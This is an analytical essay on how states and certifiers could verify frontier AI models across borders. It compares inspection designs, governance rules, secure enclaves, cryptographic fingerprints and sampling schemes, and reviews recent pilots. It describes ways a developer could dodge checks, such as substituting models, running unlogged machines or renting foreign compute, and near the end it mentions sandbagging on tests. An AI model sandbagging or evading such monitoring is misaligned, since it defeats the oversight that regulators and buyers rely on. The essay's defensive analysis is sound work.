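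An inspection arrangement like the one between Argentina and Brazil would be harder to build between the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programs at roughly similar stages, while the United States believes it is ahead in AI and so has more to lose by revealing its work. An inspector with full access to a computer might also copy a model's weights, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot take a centrifuge home. Other countries would benefit only if the two governments published their findings.

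In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent said before their November meeting that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could show each government how the other designs its tests without giving either access to a model.

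The November meeting in Shenzhen produced less than that, at least in public. Afterwards, Bessent described an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military decision. Trump said he and Xi would create some shared safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Chinese state media as saying Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. None of these accounts mentions inspectors, and AsiaOne does not report that the exchange of testing methods took place.

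Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He may well be right, but Argentina and Brazil did not begin with a treaty either. Comparing test methods would be a sensible first step, as the presidents' visits were, because two inspectorates that measure different things cannot check each other's work.

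### Canada's board and Britain's compact

Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and 16 other countries want something broader than a bilateral deal. In September 2026 they told the UN General Assembly that members should explore creating an international institution to set standards and "enable verification". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Three weeks earlier, a White House official had said that Washington would press G20 countries not to create new oversight bodies for AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

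Canada's version is a "technology stability board", which Prime Minister Mark Carney called for in a Bloomberg interview in September (CityNews, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). In June, he had already compared the American shutdown of Anthropic's models with the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that in both cases too many people depended on a few closely connected systems (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

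Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and he chaired from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It monitors risks and recommends rules, but its members have no legal duty to follow them, and national supervisors still examine the banks.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious body that would evaluate models before release to check that they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The body would need access to unreleased models, and the Financial Stability Board's rules provide no precedent for that. The ministers' reported remarks do not specify who would vote, who would pay or what would happen if a host refused.

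On 3 December Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the need for a global safety board had become more urgent. He did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The board has some support in Europe. Uuk summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to back it.

A weaker board could still be useful. Regulators from the countries where a large international bank operates meet in a "supervisory college" to share what they know about it. A similar college for each leading AI developer could bring together its home regulator and those of its main markets. The home regulator could still withhold information, but it would have to do so in front of the others, who could compare what they know.

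Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The leaders would then have until their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 to agree, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

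Certification has to start from a written standard, and this plan would supply one. If Belmar and Arden both used it, they would at least agree on what Heron had to pass. But the G20 has no inspectors, and because it works by consensus, any member, including the United States, can weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Politico, describes the difficulty of reconciling American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

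Britain also intends to seek an international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may help it act as the "honest broker" Burnham has promised, since no British rules would be at stake. It also means Britain will negotiate without a law that could close its market to uninspected models.

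In November France organized a joint call for independent assessments, backed by governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

### Can private verifiers keep facts apart from politics?

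Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, thinks private bodies could examine AI systems. Fathom wants government-licensed verifiers to compete for developers' business, and developers that take part to gain some legal protection. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that an independent institution is necessary because the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them.

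Freedman also says such verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that governments make. Scholl replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that facts have no such protection. He points out that research showing vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

Scholl's argument is mostly about money. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to a more compliant competitor. The US government had approved these agencies too. Agencies lost business at once if they were strict, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because they would not bear all the harm from a disaster.

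An invented example shows how much harm shopping around can do. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 10% chance of passing. A developer that can keep trying until one says yes has a chance of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The dangerous model passes four times as often, even though none of the five certifiers is corrupt or unusually careless. The same arithmetic applies when governments accept any member's certificate. Requiring developers to disclose every failed attempt would remove much of the advantage of trying more than once.

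Scholl considers random assignment but says it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. That conclusion seems premature, because verifiers could compete for the regulator's confidence instead of the developers' business, with more assignments going to those whose findings hold up when someone repeats the tests. But the regulator would then decide whose findings had held up, and a government could use that power to reward agreeable verifiers.

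LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong. An insurer could also refuse to cover a model it was not allowed to examine, which would give developers a reason to argue for access. However, the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer could pay.

Freedman is partly right about host states. A verifier that had already published its findings on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have made it easier to judge whether the Amazon researchers had discovered anything serious. The Commerce Department could still have issued its order, because it did not have to prove its case to anyone. A government that licenses a verifier can also threaten to revoke the licence. Hadfield, Freedman's co-author, seems to accept some of this, since *What Markets Can and Can't Do for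 AI Governance* says that governments can do some things that private governance cannot.

A verifier would be safer with licences from several governments. If Arden revoked its licence, the verifier could keep working for Belmar and say publicly why Arden had revoked it. Arden could still deny the verifier access to any copy of Heron that never left the country.

### Rules that limit a host's influence

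Small differences in a body's rules can matter as much as the choice between these designs.

Voting rules determine whether a host state or its accuser has to find allies. Members of the World Heritage Committee can vote on their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not taken effect, an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes to begin. An accused host would need 31 members to take its side under the chemical rules, but only 22 to oppose the inspection or abstain under the test ban. An AI body that expects pressure from powerful hosts should use the chemical convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

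Trager and colleagues suggest a board with seats for technical experts, civil society, and states both with and without frontier AI. This would reduce the hosts' influence, but a host might leave a body where countries with less at stake could easily outvote it.

Funding can come from developers, one government or many. War on the Rocks reports that CAISI has had about $30 million in total since 2024 and has roughly 30 staff. Rasser wants Congress to fund his agency because fees would make it depend on the companies it reviews. That is reasonable for an American agency, but an international one would need many contributors. The United Nations caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22%. Losing 22% would do far more harm than losing the 6% that the World Anti-Doping Agency managed without, so an AI body would be safer with a lower cap or a reserve to cover a year without its largest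 contributor.

A host state could influence a certifier through the choice of its directors and inspectors. Rasser recommends fixed, staggered terms for directors, which would stop a new government from replacing them all at once. The IAEA lets states refuse particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced experts on uranium enrichment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may reject inspectors on a standing list in advance, but not after it learns that an inspection is coming. A limit on the number of refusals would further protect the certifier.

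Published criteria would make it harder for a host to choose assessors for political reasons. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have a standards agency publish such criteria for the "trusted partners" who see American models early. AISI could then at least apply and, if rejected, ask why. But the same proposal would have the Defense Department designate the outside assessors, which would leave the choice with the host.

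Publication rules should set a deadline as well as the required content. If the rules give a certification body 30 days to publish its verdict, the scope of its tests and a list of what it could not see, a host state that wants to suppress negative findings has to do so openly. The body can still keep details of how to carry out an attack secret. Requiring every member to agree before publication gives the host a veto over the findings.

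The rule for suspending a certificate is the hardest to get right. If a certificate stays valid after the certifier loses access, the host state can preserve a favourable result by keeping the certifier out. Automatic suspension prevents this, but it lets a government punish a developer it dislikes by cutting off access. Rasser recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months before the June order, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. He does not claim that the order was retaliation, but a future government could use a lapse in certification to retaliate.

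A certifier could reduce the problem by using separate statuses for "failed" and "unverified since a given date by order of the state". Buyers would still know that nobody was checking the model. A hospital could keep an existing service for a few months while it looked for a replacement, but refuse to buy the next version until inspections resumed.

### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each design has reasonably good rules.

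| Design | Denial of access | Capture | Rival certificates | Disputed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | Avoids most foreign visits, but outsiders must trust the host's regulator | Vulnerable if members protect powerful states | Good among members; excluded states may form their own bloc | Fair: can certify "jurisdictions" without calling them states |
| International inspectorate with managed access | Good if the host joins; no help if it stays out | Fair, with many funders and no vote on one's own case | Good among members | Fair: can use special agreements, as in Taiwan |
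| Mutual recognition of national tests | Weak: each country relies on what others can see | Weak: each host controls its own institute | Good for shallow tests, but invites developers to shop around | Weak: members must accept one another's official bodies |
| Paired inspection by rivals | Good while both want to see the other's models | Good against one side; weak if both collude | Good between the two; others may not accept the result | Fair, if both agree that inspections do not affect their claims |
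| Licensed private verifiers | Weak: the host can forbid access | Weak if developers choose them or one state licenses them | Weak unless someone else assigns the verifier | Fair: they recognise no government, but still need permits |
| Technology Stability Board, if it follows its financial model | Weak: it could only recommend access | Fair: no member controls it, but each could block a decision | Fair: could promote a common standard | Unsettled |
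| G20 standards | None: no inspectors | Weak: any member can dilute the text | Fair: a shared standard makes results comparable | None |

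## Can a model be checked without handing it to a foreign inspector?

Managed access would require inspectors to test a model without gaining the means to copy it. Commercial hardware already makes this possible for small models, if neither side tries very hard to cheat. Nobody has shown that it works for the largest models, or against a government determined to break the protection.

The host has good reason to worry that a thorough inspection could expose training methods, customers' data or work for the armed forces, as well as the weights. The inspector also needs to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions can train the model to pass them. In an ordinary evaluation, one side has to expose its secrets, because either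 the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer hands over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator.

A certifier also can't judge a model just by reading its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, says the science of interpreting models' inner workings is not yet good enough to prove anything reliably to an outsider. The certifier therefore has to test how the model behaves, and later confirm that customers are using the model it tested.

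### People, proofs and machines

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify about each other's AI. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Existing techniques fit fairly naturally under these headings, though secure chips could go under either of the last two.

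| Approach | What it can check | Whom both sides have to trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: auditors, site visits, whistleblowers | Records, decisions and conduct, including matters of judgement | Inspectors to keep secrets; the host to show them the real thing | In use, mostly with shallow access |
| Proof: fingerprints, zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a particular model produced a particular answer | The mathematics, and the software that carries it out | Fingerprints are routine; proofs are still too slow for the largest models |
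| Infrastructure: secure chips, sealed facilities, network taps, power meters | What is running on the machines, or roughly how much | Chip makers, and whoever builds and guards the site | Secure chips are on sale and in pilots; much of the rest is at the prototype stage |

Human inspectors can notice things nobody thought to ask about, such as a locked room or a nervous engineer, but this also makes them a security risk, because they remember what they see. Harack argues for using software instead because both sides can read every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing it shouldn't. However, such a program will miss the unexpected things a human inspector could notice.

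### How the tools work

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint or to make two different files that share one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint, keep the weights secret and later prove which file it meant.

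The fingerprint identifies the file without describing it. Any change to the file, harmless or dangerous, produces a new fingerprint. For example, developers often compress a model so that it costs less to run, and the compressed version has a different fingerprint even if it behaves almost identically. The certifier would have to test and list that version as well.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing why. A model produces an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The developer's computer can encode that series so that a single false step would change almost all of the encoding. The inspector's computer then checks a few randomly chosen places in the encoding, and added random numbers keep those places from revealing the weights. The inspector learns that the model with the published fingerprint gave this answer to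 this question.

This kind of proof doesn't require trusting the chip, which makes it attractive to rivals. But producing a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than producing the answer, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Several groups have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and the workshop's organisers think real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

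Secure hardware is faster. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run a program inside an enclave, an encrypted area that even the machine's owner can't ordinarily read. In a process called remote attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a report of which software it has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. This lets an inspector in another country confirm that the agreed program is running, provided the manufacturer built the chip honestly and nobody has stolen the keys.

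### One inspection, step by step

Suppose the fictional company Calder wants a certificate for its model Heron but won't give the certifier the weights. The procedure below combines steps from a 2024 trial with Harack's proposal for a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

1. Calder and the certifier agree on the test program, the machines and exactly what may leave the facility. They write the program using made-up stand-ins for the model and the questions, so neither needs the other's secrets to prepare.
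2. Calder publishes a fingerprint of Heron's weights, filters and standing instructions. The certifier publishes a fingerprint of its questions, so it can't change them after seeing the results.
3. The facility's chips report what software they have loaded, and both sides compare the report with the program they approved.
4. Each side sends its files in encrypted form, and only the enclave can unlock them. It recalculates the fingerprints and stops if they don't match.
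5. The test runs. The scores leave the facility, signed together with the fingerprints, and the machine erases everything else.
6. Once Heron is on sale, Calder's servers record a fingerprint of every request and answer. The certifier picks some at random. Calder sends the originals to the facility, which checks them against the record, runs the requests again on the certified Heron and compares the answers.

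Limiting the size of the results makes the model much harder to steal. If Heron's weights take up one terabyte and each run may release 10 kilobytes, a thief would need 100 million runs to extract them all. A password would fit in the results of a single run, however, so Calder still has to read the test program carefully.

In the sixth step, hospital patients' questions would stay inside the facility. Calder should add a random number to each request before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone could guess that a patient had asked about a particular drug, calculate the fingerprint of that question, and look for it in the record.

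Running a request again doesn't always reproduce the answer, even when the operator is honest. Models often choose words partly at random, so Calder would have to record the random numbers as well. Chips can also get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order, which may change a word in the answer. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype meant to solve this problem.

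### How many answers should the certifier check?

The certifier can't rerun millions of answers, but a random sample can reveal a good deal. If a share *p* of the answers comes from another model, and the certifier recognises every such answer, then the chance that a sample of *n* answers contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If Calder secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, each sampled answer has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 300 sampled answers are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the certifier catches Calder about 95% of the time.

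| Share from another model | Share of those the certifier recognises | Chance of catching at least one in 300 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | All | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Three hundred answers are about as informative for a service that gives a billion answers a year as for one that gives a million, because the size of the sample matters more than the size of the service. But the calculation assumes that the record is complete, that Calder can't predict which answers the certifier will pick, and that the certifier recognises substitutes.

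Calder could get round the check by running a second model on machines that keep no record, since samples from the official record would not include that model's answers. Network taps, which copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines, would help the certifier find such gaps. So would power meters, since a machine reported as idle shouldn't be drawing much electricity. Neither helps if the extra machines are in a building the certifier doesn't know about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks that rely on tracking hardware.

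Substitution could also be rare and deliberate. A company saving money at busy times would probably replace far more than 1% of its answers, which a small sample would reveal. If Arden's government ordered Calder to give altered answers to one Belmar ministry, the share might be one in 100,000, and 300 samples would almost certainly miss it. The certifier could instead draw 300 samples from each important customer, but it would have to decide in advance which customers somebody might want to deceive.

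False alarms are another difficulty. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails to match when the facility reruns it, an honest Calder has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in a sample of 300 answers. The certifier could require two mismatches before it acts, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 4% but lower its chance of catching the 1% substitution to just over 80%. The certifier would do better to respond to a mismatch by drawing a larger sample than by withdrawing the certificate.

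### What the pilots have achieved

The 2024 trial involved Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with other organisations' private data. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public set of biology questions. The two sides prepared, approved and ran the test in 28 minutes and 3 seconds, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

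Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of under 5% from the secure chips, so most of the delay came from people reaching agreement. That matters for tests in which the inspector has to improvise. If a team looking for ways around Heron's safeguards changed its program 40 times, and both sides spent 28 minutes on each change, they would need almost 19 hours of meetings. Two governments would probably take longer to agree on each change than two groups of enthusiasts on a call.

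In August 2026 the same software protected real secrets when Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the answers either. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and Singapore's institute wrote its own about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

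In the pilot, a government body tested another country's private model without getting hold of it, which is the closest anyone has come to what a foreign certifier needs. However, the accounts all come from participants, and the test was fairly easy because the model, Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones. The workshop's organisers say that current secure hardware is typically not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. The Nvidia H100 chips in the pilot hold 80 gigabytes each, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a large group could leak information about the model.

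The test also ran in Google's own cloud. Secure chips offer limited protection against someone who can open the machine and tamper with it. Here that was Google, so Singapore's questions were the secrets most exposed to a physical attack. If the machines had been in Singapore, Google's weights would have been at risk instead. There is no reason to think either side would have tried such an attack, but less friendly governments would want a site that neither controls alone.

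Other projects are trying to make cheating harder. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that reruns requests on a rack of Nvidia chips fitted with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A government-funded team tries to fool a set of machines belonging to another company, Lucid Computing. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its results should be more useful than a demonstration by the builders. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between the US government's testers and OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and test questions confidential.

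Developers have their own reasons to want some of this technology. A company that can prove which model is running can also detect tampering by an employee or intruder. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would sign each answer to show which set of weights produced it. A certifier could then use equipment the developer had already installed for its own protection.

### How much could states verify today?

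*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford researchers, concludes that states could already verify many AI agreements, and that a few years of serious work would let them verify rules about the development and use of AI in data centres. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, better algorithms rapidly reduce the need for chips, and spies and armed forces use AI for secret work that treaties might have to cover.

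The agreements that the report considers verifiable today involve sharing knowledge, transferring chips or pooling resources for a common project. A certifier of frontier models needs something much closer to rules about what data centres compute, which the report considers unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One route would require states to put specially built checking equipment in data centres and set up a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after those five years.

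Certifying one model is easier than policing a treaty, though. Calder would only have to prove that Heron produced certain answers. A treaty banning models above some size would need evidence that nobody was training one anywhere, which is much harder to get. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the workshop's organisers also say that many of the methods aren't ready for large-scale use.

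The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious than the Oxford report about checks built into hardware. It found no consensus on whether they could work between states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible, so a certifier shouldn't plan around the cheapest estimate. The two documents aren't fully independent, since Harack, Trager and at least two of their co-authors took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. The disagreement was therefore among a fairly small group of specialists.

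Harack thinks today's secure chips are probably good enough to protect commercial models but may not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. They could be enough for a model that helps hospitals with paperwork. But both governments might work very hard to steal a model that can break into banks, so the models that most need outside testing are also the hardest to protect during it.

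### Consent, chips and meaning

A government can still refuse to allow the test under any of these methods. If the sealed facility is in Arden, Arden can lock the door or cut the power. If it is in Belmar, Arden may treat sending the weights there as an export, even though nobody in Belmar can read them. A jointly guarded site in a neutral country would spread control more evenly, but Arden would still have to let the weights leave. Arden could also stop the later sampling by forbidding Calder to send more records.

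When Washington reportedly wanted AISI to wait for new models in September 2026, an official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Fear of theft may therefore not be the government's main reason for refusing. A sealed test wouldn't have met the official's concern if it revealed real flaws in common software. A test on software with deliberately planted flaws might have measured the model's hacking skill without showing anyone how to attack a real system, though American officials could still have insisted on going first.

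Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. Nvidia is an American company, so a Chinese inspector who relies on its signed reports has to believe that the US government hasn't obtained its keys or had a hidden weakness built in. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Each side could open and inspect randomly chosen chips, which would be easier if the designs were published. They could also run the same test on one chip from each country and compare the results. A false result would then go unnoticed only if both makers had falsified it in the same way. But the weights would have to pass through two suspect chips, which creates more opportunities for theft.

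For these reasons, the workshop's organisers think that checks a data centre runs on itself won't be enough when a hostile state controls the building. Sensors outside the machines, which measure power use or other physical signs, are harder to manipulate in some ways. Their readings give only a rough picture of what the machines are doing, which makes them weaker as evidence but easier for a secretive host to accept.

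Rivals may be able to develop some of this equipment together, and an inspector is more likely to trust a device that engineers from their own country helped to design. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification research suitable for such cooperation. Some Chinese scholars are interested too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues for records that nobody can secretly alter and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Neither publication commits a government to anything.

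Finally, the two governments have to agree on what a result means. Suppose Heron completes 12 of 400 hacking tasks. The facility can prove this count, but it can't settle whether 12 is too many for a hospital system. Arden and Belmar should choose the limit before the test, when neither knows which limit will suit it. They also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it recognises a test or has been trained to hide an ability. Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems in evaluating models. A sealed facility doesn't solve it, because the enclave would accurately report a misleading score.

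Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to detect. In the August pilot, Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, so it would have had trouble disputing a result that rested on a faulty question. A foreign buyer who sees only a score has the same problem. The certifier could retire some questions after each round and publish them. If it had fingerprinted each question separately, anyone could check the published ones against their fingerprints. It couldn't publish questions about making a pathogen, so each government would probably need a few trusted experts to read those and vouch for them. Even a largely automated inspection would therefore depend partly on people who know the other side's secrets.
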